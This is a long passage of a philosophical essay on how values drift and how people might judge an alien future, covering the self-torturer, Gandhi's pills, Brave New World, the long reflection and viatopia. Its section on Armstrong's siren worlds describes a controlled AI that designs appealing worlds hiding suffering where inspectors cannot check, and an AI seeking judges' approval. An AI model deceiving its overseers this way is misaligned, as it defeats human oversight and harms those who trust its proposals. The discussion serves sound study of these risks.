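People might remember more change than actually happened. To check this for personality, the researchers compared their participants' reports with a separate American study that had measured about 3,800 adults twice, roughly ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the reported ones. The researchers had no such check for values. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) later found that the gap between remembered and predicted change was larger among Americans than among Japanese participants, partly because Americans took a more negative view of their own past.

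Predicting little change can also be sensible. Suppose a man expects his score for concern with tradition to shift by two points over ten years, but has no idea whether it will go up or down. His best single guess is his present score, although he is sure it will be wrong. Some of what looks like an illusion may therefore be uncertainty about direction. Either way, when someone recoils from utopia, "I would never like that" deserves less confidence than people usually give it. But the research gives no reason to think that they will move towards utopia rather than away from it.

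People tend to see decline when they look back at how their society has changed. In "The Illusion of Moral Decline" (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 questions that American pollsters asked between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was getting better or worse. On 84% of them, a majority said it was getting worse. Surveys from dozens of other countries showed a similar pattern.

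They then looked at how people described the morality of their own time. They found 107 questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, with over four million responses in total. If morality had been collapsing, the answers should have become more negative, but they hardly changed. On average, the year in which people answered accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers.

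Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about the bad behaviour of their contemporaries, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. In line with this, participants saw much less moral decline, or none, when they thought about people they knew personally or the years before they were born.

People who lived through a social change have experienced both periods, as Mill required, but they may remember the earlier one as better than it was. Asking them may therefore not settle whether the change was good, and an old person's sense that things have got worse is weak evidence against a new society.

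The study is less informative about the changes that would make a future seem alien, because it concerns honesty, helpfulness and respect, which people in 1950 valued as much as people do now. Two generations can agree about how religion or sexual custom has changed and disagree about whether the change was a decline. Steady answers could even conceal an improvement. A woman whose boss called her "sweetheart" in 1965 might have said yes when a pollster asked whether everyone had treated her with respect that day. If her granddaughter would say no after the same treatment, the same proportion of yeses in 2015 would mean that people were treated with more respect, by a standard the grandmother may have had to learn.

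## When acceptable steps lead somewhere bad

Gradual growth might take people to a strange future without anyone acting against their own values. But people can approve of every step and still end up somewhere terrible. Changes too small to object to may add up to a change that the first generation would have fought. People may also approve of a change only because somebody has arranged for them to approve of it.

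### Small turns that add up

We can represent a society's values as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the two societies' values agree. If the arrows point the same way, the cosine is 1, and whatever one society counts as progress is also progress by the other's standards. If they are at right angles, it is 0, and one society's progress is neither a gain nor a loss by the other's standards. If they point in opposite directions, it is −1, and one society's progress is a loss by the other's.

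Now suppose the arrow turns 5 degrees in the same direction with each generation, and a generation approves of its children's values if the agreement is at least 0.99.

| Generations after the first | Angle from the first | Agreement with the first | Agreement with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 18 | 90° | 0 | 0.996 |
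| 36 | 180° | −1 | 0.996 |

If a generation lasts thirty years, agreement with the founders falls to zero after 540 years, even though no parent disapproves of their children's values.

Multiplying 0.996 by itself eighteen times gives 0.93. On average, that figure would be right if each generation turned in a random direction, because many of the turns would cancel out, but it is badly wrong if something keeps pushing values the same way. The figure alone is therefore not enough to reassure the founders.

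The founders would also mind the later turns far more than the early ones. By their standards, the first turn is a loss of 0.004 and the eighteenth is a loss of 0.087, over twenty times as much. But the people who make the eighteenth turn measure it against their own arrow, so by their standards the loss is again 0.004.

The turning in the model need not be bad. Suppose the founders kept slaves, and the best possible values lie at right angles to theirs. The same eighteen turns could take the society from no agreement with the best values to complete agreement, and each generation would approve just as readily. We therefore can't tell from the approvals alone whether the society's values have become better or worse.

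The arrow leaves out the reasons real people usually have for changing their values. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a series of changes to his own values, each supported by an argument. He begins by wanting to care more about other people. The more altruistic Armstrong also cares about animals, and the next version sees no reason to rank humans above them. The one after that cannot say exactly where sentience begins, so he extends his concern to all living things. The border between living and non-living things is unclear too, so later versions come to value everything. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve whatever is left.

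Some of these arguments are poor. For example, sentience may have no sharp boundary, but that doesn't make a bacterium as sentient as a dog. Several of Armstrong's readers made similar objections, though they disagreed about which step went wrong. One imagined asking an AI to make him clever enough to identify the first bad step, and the AI asking him in return how to tell which upgrades were safe.

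Armstrong answers that once he knows where the path ends, he will change the path. Another reader offered the counterexample of a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next. The man's prediction is correct, but he is wrong to treat it as an objection to rights for black people.

Armstrong wants his initial values to take precedence whenever a later self's values conflict sharply with them. In the model, this limits the total distance that values can move. If they can never move more than 30 degrees from the founders' values, agreement with the founders cannot fall below 0.87. But if the best values are 90 degrees from the founders' values, the society has to stop when its agreement with the best values is only 0.5. A limit strict enough to prevent a disaster can also prevent a large moral improvement. As one of Armstrong's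 readers pointed out, a committed racist who can veto any values he now finds objectionable will remain a racist.

Later generations would also have little reason of their own to respect the limit. The sixth generation would prefer a limit centred on its own values, and if every generation can move the centre, the limit prevents nothing.

### The self-torturer and Gandhi

People can go wrong in small steps even if their values stay the same. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) imagines a man wearing a device that applies an electric current to him at settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. He gets $10,000 each time he turns the dial up by one, and he can never turn it down. At every setting, going one further seems worth it. By 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give all the money back to return to 0.

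His preferences form a cycle: he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. One explanation is that he is wrong about the small steps. If all 1,000 turns together do him more than $10 million worth of harm, and the harms of the turns add up, at least one turn must do more than $10,000 worth. He would then be wrong to assume that a turn makes no difference because he cannot feel one.

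Quinn accepted the man's preferences as they were. He thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he would still prefer to go one step further when he got there. Andreou thinks the puzzle is usually misdescribed, because someone with circular preferences has no overall ranking in which 1,000 comes below 0. She points out that people judge options one at a time, as fine or terrible, as well as comparing them in pairs. A slowly changing society could likewise ask from time to time whether its way of life had become terrible, and not only whether this year was slightly better than last.

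This would not protect Gandhi in Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses. They then offer him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives.

Gandhi might think it reasonable to take five pills, because at 95% of his original pacifism he can still be sure of acting on his ideals. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95% and cares a little less about those ideals. If he is always willing to become five points more murderous than he currently is, he will aim for 90% once he reaches 95%, and for 85% once he reaches 90%. After a hundred pills, he will have a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

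Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse even the first pill, since at 99% he would probably behave almost exactly as before. He recommends a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary line that people treat as special and commit to defending. For example, Gandhi could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. At 95%, he would wish the fence stood at 90%, but he would have a strong reason to stop.

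The self-torturer suffers at the end and regrets what he did, so we can learn from his later judgement, but the final Gandhi has no regrets. If an alien society came about as he did, its inhabitants would say they were glad, so surveying them would not reveal a problem.

Gandhi's fence also works better than a limit on total change. He knows from the start that he must not become a murderer, so he can rule that out and let his taste in food or music change freely. People approaching a strange future might similarly rule out a few outcomes they were sure they didn't want. But a fence protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of, and a danger may be easy to miss when it begins with kindness, as Armstrong's path to destroying all life did.

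### Approval that somebody has produced

The conditions people are asked to judge may also shape their approval. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants them, so if satisfying wants is all that matters, he has lost nothing. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it changes like this to fit what is available, without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content, and from learning by experience. The fox will want the grapes again once he can reach them, whereas someone who has lived in the country and learned what is good about it will probably go on liking it even when they could move back to the city.

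The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of them, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln for many years. Women there earned less than men and could not move up to better jobs, and she seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum does not take her acceptance as evidence that the arrangement was fair. Even when nobody complains, she judges a society by what its members can do and be, such as whether they can live in good health and plan their own lives.

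This approach helps people who have stopped hoping for anything better, but it also allows a philosopher to overrule them. Nussbaum reduces this danger by asking what people can do, not what they choose to do, so she has no objection to a nun who has enough food but chooses to fast. She still has to defend her list of important abilities to anyone who rejects it, and she cannot do that by counting how many people want those abilities.

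The state in Huxley's *Brave New World* shapes people from before birth instead of waiting for them to adapt. It grows embryos in bottles and stunts those it intends for menial work. Nurses give babies electric shocks as they crawl towards books and flowers, and recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Adults take a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. Their preferences might pass Elster's test, because most of them would still avoid books if the libraries reopened.

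Their contentment does not show that their society is good, because the same conditioning would have made them equally content with a much crueller one. If an outsider thinks the society has a 50% chance of being good, and that conditioning would make 99% of people content either way, then learning that nearly everyone is content should leave the estimate at 50%. Their contentment isn't evidence that the society is bad either, so critics have to point to something else, such as its lack of science and deep love.

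Somebody who thinks pleasure is the only good can reply that the contentment itself makes the society good, whoever produced it, and was never meant as evidence that the society is good. The argument works only against people who think the society must be good because its members approve of it.

Carlsmith describes two subtler cases in *On the limits of idealized values*. In the first, a novel with no falsehoods or direct errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who care only about their own interests. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you discover that the novel would convert you too. This looks to you now like brainwashing, though if you read the novel you would believe it had shown you a more compelling vision of life.

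The second case is a machine that produces bliss. Its reward signals are so strong that people who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good. The signals are the same kind that travel, good food or romantic love produce. You now care about many things besides pleasure, but you know that trying the machine would change your mind. You might then have discovered how good the experience was, or you might just have acquired an addiction you were happy with.

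In both cases you can predict exactly what you would think afterwards, but you can't use that prediction to decide whether to go ahead. A free and well-informed adult could choose to read the novel or enter the machine, while people in *Brave New World* never had such a choice.

### Marks of growth

To tell growth from corruption, people could look at how a change comes about. Five marks seem to point towards growth:

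1. The people who change approve both beforehand and afterwards.
2. They change in response to reasons, and not because of a method that could have instilled anything.
3. They can explain the change to their earlier selves.
4. They can still hear criticism and choose alternatives.
5. Nobody has manipulated them for their own benefit.

The table applies these marks to a slaveholding society that comes to reject slavery, a student who learns to love difficult music, the conditioning in *Brave New World*, and the novel that makes people egoists.

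| Mark | Abolishing slavery | Difficult music | *Brave New World* | Egoist novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before and after | No | Yes | No | No |
| Responds to reasons | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Can explain it to earlier selves | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Criticism and alternatives | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No manipulator who benefits | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Abolition fails the first mark because slaveholders opposed it. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners, which it probably wouldn't have needed to do if they had welcomed the change. The first mark also counts against ordinary childhoods, since nobody approves of their upbringing in advance.

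The second mark correctly rules out lessons played to sleeping children, which could have taught them anything. But the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in the 1960s that people come to like many things simply by encountering them often. A student might have come to love advertising jingles in much the same way. Carlsmith notes that people also become attached to their home town and their family largely whatever these are like, and few of us would call that corruption. The novel, however, passes because its content is what converts people, and a different story would not have had the same effect.

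An abolitionist in the 1780s could explain the case against slavery to people who still defended it. But *Brave New World* also satisfies the third mark. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten rulers of Huxley's world, explains clearly to an outsider why the state gave up art and science for stability. A new egoist could explain the change to their earlier self by handing over the novel, which would persuade them too. The music student can describe what to listen for, but her earlier self would have to listen for it herself to understand fully. A strict version of this mark would rule out any good that people can appreciate only after long growth.

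Mond's society fails the fourth mark because he keeps forbidden books locked in a safe and sends dissenters to remote islands. An egoist, by contrast, can still read moral philosophy and argue with kind friends, but is unmoved by them. The mark also needs careful wording, because it would be absurd if abolition failed it for taking away the option of owning people.

Mond is also a problem for the fifth mark. He was a promising physicist who gave up his research to govern, and he says he now serves other people's happiness and not his own. If that is true, he manipulates everyone without benefiting much. Enslaved people who campaigned for abolition had a great deal to gain from it but manipulated nobody. So the manipulation is what matters, whoever gains. But then we need to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which the marks were supposed to help us do.

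Abolition and the egoist novel have the same results in the table, so someone who thinks the first was growth and the second corruption cannot explain the difference by these five marks, however they weigh them. They could ask what everyone affected by the change would want. Enslaved people wanted abolition, whereas the people an egoist stops helping would object to the novel. This separates the two cases, but an egoist will answer that other people's wishes are no reason to change back. So we have to make a moral judgement about whose wishes count, and cannot rely only on how the change came about.

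Nora Ammann nevertheless thinks that much depends on the process. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence them. These systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann's examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, much like Callard's music student. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the objection to Elsa's case must concern how she acquired it. Ammann suggests asking how far people direct a change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, her third example, becomes obsessed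 with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed its recommendations to make money, and watching such videos can become compulsive.

Some good changes give people no chance to stop, like a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to pause halfway. Ammann accepts that her approach will sometimes rule out good changes, such as instantly making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. She thinks that giving up the requirement would risk something much worse.

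Her test may also permit too much, because being able to turn back protects people only while they still care about their reasons for doing so. Gandhi takes every pill freely and can stop whenever he likes, but he loses the wish to stop. Somebody halfway through the egoist novel may be losing it too.

Researchers who study actual conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, includes instructions for deciding whether a conversation has distorted somebody's values. The instructions do not count a change as distortion if the user thinks about the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. They also exclude changes that follow naturally from correcting a factual mistake. This seems right for most conversations, but someone who had just become an egoist would also feel that their new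 view was authentic. A classifier that relies on this feeling will detect half-hearted conversions more easily than complete ones.

### Drift in whole cultures

A culture's values can also change without persuasion. In one of the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says arguments rarely change values and people mostly go along with their world as it changes. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this wasn't true of him. If Hanson is right about most people, the second mark would disqualify much of what we call moral progress.

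In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that culture has lost the process that used to correct it. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that adopted a harmful way of life. Today, he argues, the world's elites share almost a single culture, and cultures hardly ever die because of peace and wealth. Admired activists keep changing this shared culture's norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society can survive with them.

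His main example is falling birth rates. He points out that the Amish and the Haredim, strict religious groups with large families, have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 people would grow to about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* replies that a lot can happen in fifty or a hundred years, and that the Amish might become more liberal as they grow.

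Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that natural selection no longer keeps adaptive. A society can drift in this sense even when it has good reasons for changing, for example if it decides after careful thought to have very few children. Breeding rapidly out of unexamined habit would not count as drift. Hanson (2026) warns that civilisations may go on falling and rising unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. Even if he is right, a culture could adapt well enough to last without being good.

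Hanson also suggests why values might keep changing in the same direction in *Staying Like Foragers*. He argues that farming forced people to accept hierarchy, hard work and strict religion, and that as they grew richer and safer, they returned to habits that had come more naturally to their foraging ancestors, such as leisure, travel, equality and sexual freedom. To test this, he asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each change. In the century up to 2026, 89% of the changes they could classify were towards foraging habits, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

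This is weak evidence, since the same models chose the changes and classified them, and a category as broad as "forager" can cover a lot of modern life. But if wealth pushes values steadily in one direction, the rotating arrow is a better model of the recent past than a random walk. It would also mean the direction could reverse if people became poor again.

Selection can undermine a value even when people welcome each step. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are willing to cooperate if they can trust others to do the same, and others are selfish. An AI that will not cheat on its user's behalf makes the user's promises credible, so the willing cooperators begin to cooperate. But the same commitment gives selfish preferences a material advantage, and over time fewer people have cooperative ones. In populations that start out mixed,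 demand for the moral AI eventually falls to zero. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can last without selection against those who favour it, although selfishness can still win. The model's population is simplified, but it describes how a helpful technology could remove the values that made people want it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn of the opposite problem, that AI systems aligned with a fixed set of values could lock those values in. They use equations and simulations to study how norms develop in a population that often uses AI. Lock-in would resemble the 30-degree limit, except that it could happen without anyone choosing it. It would also violate the second half of Ammann's requirement, that AI should not prevent legitimate change.

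### Where realists and subjectivists draw the line

Realists can define growth as change that brings people's values closer to the moral truth. In the model, the truth is a fixed direction on the paper, and a turn is growth if the arrow ends up nearer to it. The five marks are then only clues to whether a change is growth. A realist can say that abolition was growth and the egoist novel corrupts its readers, even though the marks give the same results for both. But to say so, realists have to know roughly which direction is right, and each generation tends to think its own arrow points that way.

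In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, the philosopher Michael Huemer observes that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, execution and votes for women have all moved in the same direction. He says the trend has lasted for millennia, has sped up recently and affects almost every country. He thinks the best explanation is that people are discovering moral truths.

*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) answers by comparing changes in morals to changes in clothes, which have become much plainer since the time of Louis XIV. Ornate dress used to signal wealth, but it stopped impressing anyone after the Industrial Revolution, when the middle class could afford it too. This explanation doesn't require plain clothes to be objectively correct. On this account, growing wealth explains the change in morals in the same way, which is close to what Hanson says about foragers.

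Explaining a change in moral attitudes by wealth does not rule out moral discovery. People in rich countries also know more astronomy, because their countries can afford telescopes. But a realist who makes this comparison should be able to say how wealth helps people discover moral truths. Perhaps people who are not hungry or afraid can attend more to others' suffering. This would help explain the change in attitudes to torture, but it seems less relevant to sexual freedom.

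Subjectivists have no fixed direction to appeal to. In a comment on Hanson's *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, a reader trained in decision theory says that revising values you now think mistaken is "a feature, not a bug". A subjectivist can agree, but has to explain the mistake in terms of the person's own attitudes. Carlsmith points out that subjectivism also weakens the second mark. The usual objection to a method that could instil any values is that it is unlikely to lead to the truth, but subjectivists think there is no independent truth to reach. They could object instead that such a method makes people's values depend on whoever is using it, rather than on anything those people care about.

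Subjectivists could also treat the five marks as standards that most people already accept. Whether a change counted as growth or corruption would then depend on who was judging it. A subjectivist can say only that the first and eighteenth generations in the model are each right by their own standards, unless the two generations' attitudes would agree under the ideal conditions that Lewis describes.

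An altruist who is a subjectivist still has enough reason to refuse to read the novel, because she cares about other people and knows that reading it would make her stop caring. She doesn't need to show that egoists are mistaken. But once she had become an egoist, she would have an equally good reason to refuse a novel that would change her back.

A moral realist who doubts that their own generation has found the moral truth has a reason to let values change further than they would now approve of, since the unfamiliar values might be right. A subjectivist will want a reason that starts from present values, such as curiosity or a wish to let descendants make up their own minds.

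## Deciding now about a future nobody yet understands

People alive today will help decide which futures remain possible, but they will do so before they have grown in ways that might let them recognise the best one. They could insist on seeing and approving the outcome in advance. They could follow advice they don't understand, but only when it is a warning. They could also approve a way of deciding without approving any particular result, or let many kinds of society exist side by side.

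### A last look at the outcome

Yudkowsky asks whether the builders of the very powerful AI he describes should check where it would take the world before they let it act. They might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the judge rejected it, the AI would never run. The judge could not ask for improvements. Yudkowsky thinks anyone may decline to go ahead, but people who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world.

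He worries that even a tolerant judge might refuse a good future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law forced every state to treat black people as people, an idea only a few whites believed in in 1800. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that.

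A yes-or-no answer makes judging harder, because the judge has to accept or reject the whole future at once. Someone who longed for the end of slavery but could not bear interracial marriage would have no way to say so. The verdict would also depend on who was judging. Nearly 900,000 of the 5.3 million people in the United States in 1800 were enslaved, and most of them would probably have said yes to a future without slavery. The example is therefore mainly a reason to distrust judges who benefit from a present wrong. But if some present wrongs are still unnoticed, nobody can be sure of choosing a judge who doesn't benefit from them.

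A veto can be useful even if it is often mistaken. Suppose a judge would reject 95% of terrible outcomes and 80% of good ones, since both look alien to her. Given 100 of each, she would approve 20 good outcomes and 5 terrible ones. An outcome she approved would therefore have an 80% chance of being good, compared with 50% for one chosen at random, but she would also reject 80 good outcomes.

Whether that is too many depends on what happens after a refusal. Yudkowsky says a refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before, but he also expected careless AI projects to kill everyone if nobody built a safe AI first, so a series of refusals could be fatal. He would allow the builders about three tries, each with a different procedure for working out what humanity wants. If they tried sixteen, he would suspect them of looking for the result they liked. He leaves open whether a judge is needed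 at all.

### Futures that are good at being chosen

Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" give another reason to limit the number of tries. He imagines a strictly controlled evil AI that must design future worlds for people to inspect and honestly create whichever one they approve. It can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show them. It would therefore design a siren world, which seems irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering in places too complicated for people to check.

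The argument works without an evil AI. If such worlds are possible, a search through enough possible worlds will find some of them. It will also find what Armstrong calls "marketing worlds", whose features all serve to impress the inspector, though they need not hide anything evil. A population of puppets that constantly announced they were happy might well score higher than people who were happy but did not spend their days saying so.

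Suppose a billion worlds are possible. A thousand are very good, and judges would give each 90 out of 100 for appeal. One is a siren world that would score 100, and the rest would score less than 90. If people search the whole billion for the most appealing world, they are certain to choose the siren world. If they pick at random from the worlds that score at least 90, their chance of choosing it is 1 in 1,001.

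Armstrong therefore recommends settling for a world that seems good enough, or searching far fewer worlds. He suggests considering only the futures that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. There are 2²⁵ of these, or about 33.5 million. If they were a random sample of the billion worlds, they would include about 34 of the very good ones and have only a 3% chance of including the siren. He adds that they would not be a random sample, and that the method fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that is trying to win the judges' approval.

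A siren world need not look pleasant at first. The one Armstrong thinks would fool him looks complicated, wrong and frightening, but hints at something more. As he studies it, he seems to understand his own values more deeply, and he finds each of his doubts resolved in turn. Someone gradually discovering the good in an alien utopia would feel the same. The judge therefore cannot rely on her growing sense of insight, and a longer inspection would give a siren world more time to mislead her.

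This danger is smaller for a Last Judge who sees a single outcome, provided nobody designed that outcome to please her. Her inspection is an independent check if the AI works out what humanity would want without considering how she will react. But if the builders revise the AI after every refusal until she says yes, they are searching for whatever appeals to her.

### Listening for "no"

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also suggests how to treat advice from future selves whom nobody today could understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that makes sense now. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He thinks it should be easy for incomprehensible future selves to warn people that they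 will regret something, and much harder for them to demand a particular action.

His reason is that a demand rules out more of the future than a warning does. If a hundred courses are open, a warning against one leaves ninety-nine, while a demand for one leaves only that one. The more options a piece of advice would rule out, the more agreement he requires among people's extrapolated wishes, and the less he trusts selves very distant from people today.

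One might object that any demand can be rephrased as a warning. "Stop people from ageing" is worded as a prohibition, but it would change society more than most positive instructions. Yudkowsky can answer that what matters is how many options remain, not the wording. But that requires a way to count options, and it is unclear whether a world without ageing is one option or a million.

Warnings could also make the present unrecognisable. Yudkowsky wants his procedure to discover the practices that later generations will regard as crimes, as people now regard slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, buying mass-produced tools and sending children to school. If people's distant selves forbade all of these without being able to explain why, people would end up in a strange society that nobody had demanded. Cheesecake is a convenient example because it is easy to give up,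 whereas a warning against slavery in 1800 would have required the southern states to rebuild their economy.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky moves these rules out of the AI's initial design. He decided that they belonged in a description of a pleasant place to live, which he had been confusing with a procedure for asking what humanity wants. In the starting procedure, they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct. Suppose a rule says that any change, including a change to the rule itself, needs 90% agreement. If 85% of people come to think that 60% should be enough, they still can't lower the threshold. He was willing to require compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for changing them, because people would then have to compromise even to remove the requirement.

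His other reasons were that the rules were guesses, that they complicated the design, and that a good enough procedure should be able to work them out itself. He accepted that they might return if they did not obstruct improvement. But once the rules are moved, the initial procedure no longer guarantees the protection they were supposed to give. People have to trust that humanity, once consulted, would want that protection.

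This makes his other condition more important. He would hand the world to an incomprehensible will only if he could understand the reason for doing so. Without such a reason, he says, "it is hard for me to remember why I care." Patients make a similar choice when they let a surgeon perform an operation they could not follow. They can understand that she trained for years and that most of her patients recover.

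An incomprehensible will could not easily acquire a record that people can check. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, expects people to defer to advanced AI on matters of fact because it will repeatedly prove right. Patients can tell whether they have recovered, and anyone can see whether a predicted storm arrives. But if an AI recommends a good that no human being can appreciate, people can't check whether earlier recommendations of that kind succeeded. Its record of predicting storms shows that it is clever but not that its goals are good, since a paperclip maximiser could predict storms equally well.

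People could still understand the adviser's reason without it proving the adviser right. If everyone would otherwise die, people might sensibly hand control to a will they only half trusted. Yudkowsky says this about a benevolent external god, which he would rather avoid but prefers to death. Avoiding death would be a reason to accept the handover, but not to think the result would be good.

### The long reflection

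People might avoid handing the decision to anyone by giving themselves more time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests that the period might last tens of thousands of years, that people might improve their minds during it, and that they might complete it before trying to spread to the stars. In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable.

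Such a long debate is possible only in a very safe world. If humanity ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying itself each year, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000. To keep the total risk below 10%, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 95,000. Ord therefore puts safety first and reflection second in his book *The Precipice*.

It may be impossible to separate the two stages. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports that both Hanson and Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, object that people would have to settle many of the questions in advance. For example, a world that prevented anyone from building dangerous technology or leaving for another star would need laws and a way to enforce them. The entry adds that measures that make the world safer often close off options. A world government might prevent wars but leave dissenters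 nowhere to go.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) also fears that the debate would never end. People would get used to a static world in which everyone discussed values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it indefinitely. He accepts that people might slow a few kinds of change for a while to think about especially important decisions, but believes that preventing almost all irreversible change for centuries would require a world very unlike ours.

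Defenders can reply that Hanson cares less than they do about directing the future, since he thinks people now have little right to choose their descendants' values. But his worry about entrenchment applies to the defenders' own aim, because a society that came to value reflection for its own sake would keep postponing the utopia it was meant to find.

The loss from waiting depends on who bears it. Ord estimates that the part of the universe humanity could reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so ten thousand years of delay would lose only about two millionths of it. But people alive today could lose everything they have. About 60 million people die each year, and if a stranger future would have included a treatment for ageing, even fifty years of delay could lead to three billion deaths. A society could allow new medicine while postponing decisions about space, but ending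 ageing would itself change society greatly and might be hard to undo.

### A place from which to find the way

MacAskill's more recent proposal, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), is to aim for a viatopia, which he defines as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form this society might take, but a viatopia does not require a single long debate. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground, and to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career.

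He contrasts this with designing an ideal society. Past generations were confident in their utopias, which often look dystopian now, so he expects ours to look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants. He also thinks "protopianism", the policy of solving urgent problems one at a time, is insufficient for the arrival of AI far more capable than people. When many huge problems arrive together, people have to choose between, say, speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down so that they can become wiser first, and they need some idea of where they are going to make that choice.

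His sketch of a viatopia includes things that would be useful to future people whatever they wanted, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models these on John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. He adds that a viatopia should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win in the end.

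People now can recognise most of these things as good, so they could endorse a viatopia without endorsing the strange society that might follow it. But they could not be sure they had reached one, because a viatopia is by definition on track for a near-best future. If its inhabitants later chose something terrible, it may never have been a viatopia, however peaceful and thoughtful it seemed. The comparison with travellers is also incomplete, because travellers can spot their village from a hilltop only if they know what a village looks like, and people in a viatopia would still be learning how to recognise their destination.

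The list also reflects particular values. A monastic society might think abundance corrupts people, and someone who believes scripture has settled how to live will not want to keep every option open. MacAskill says the list is provisional, but any replacement would also favour some ways of deciding over others.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to limit this bias. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared ruining the future of Islam. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its morals, but each might advise the other to distrust its present opinions and consult a wiser version of all humanity. He tries to follow the advice he would want his enemies to follow. This excludes the most blatant favouritism, but the procedure still isn't neutral. The programmers in his story accept it partly because they expect wiser people to become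 Muslims. An enemy who was sure that wiser people would reject his values would not have that reason to accept it.

It also matters who takes part in the decision. In an interview recorded in February 2026 and published on the EA Forum, MacAskill argues that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views even after reflecting. People with total power are also less likely to reflect well, because nobody argues with them as an equal. He therefore wants power to be widely spread, and asks what share AIs and future generations should have. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which he says established a way of making decisions that allowed experiments and left the outcome open.

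That convention is also a warning that people excluded from designing a flexible process may wait decades for it to correct its worst fault. Enslaved people had no part in the convention, but its members counted three-fifths of them towards the number of seats each state would have in Congress, which gave slaveholding states more power. They also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. An amendment did abolish slavery in 1865, but only after almost eighty years and a civil war.

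Even a process that excluded nobody could reach a result that some participants abhorred. People who agree to a process have a reason to accept results they dislike, but not every possible result. Friends who agree to vote on where to eat have not agreed that someone with a nut allergy must eat nuts. People who approved of a long reflection could rule out a few results from the start, though each exclusion would prevent them from learning through the reflection that they were wrong about that result.

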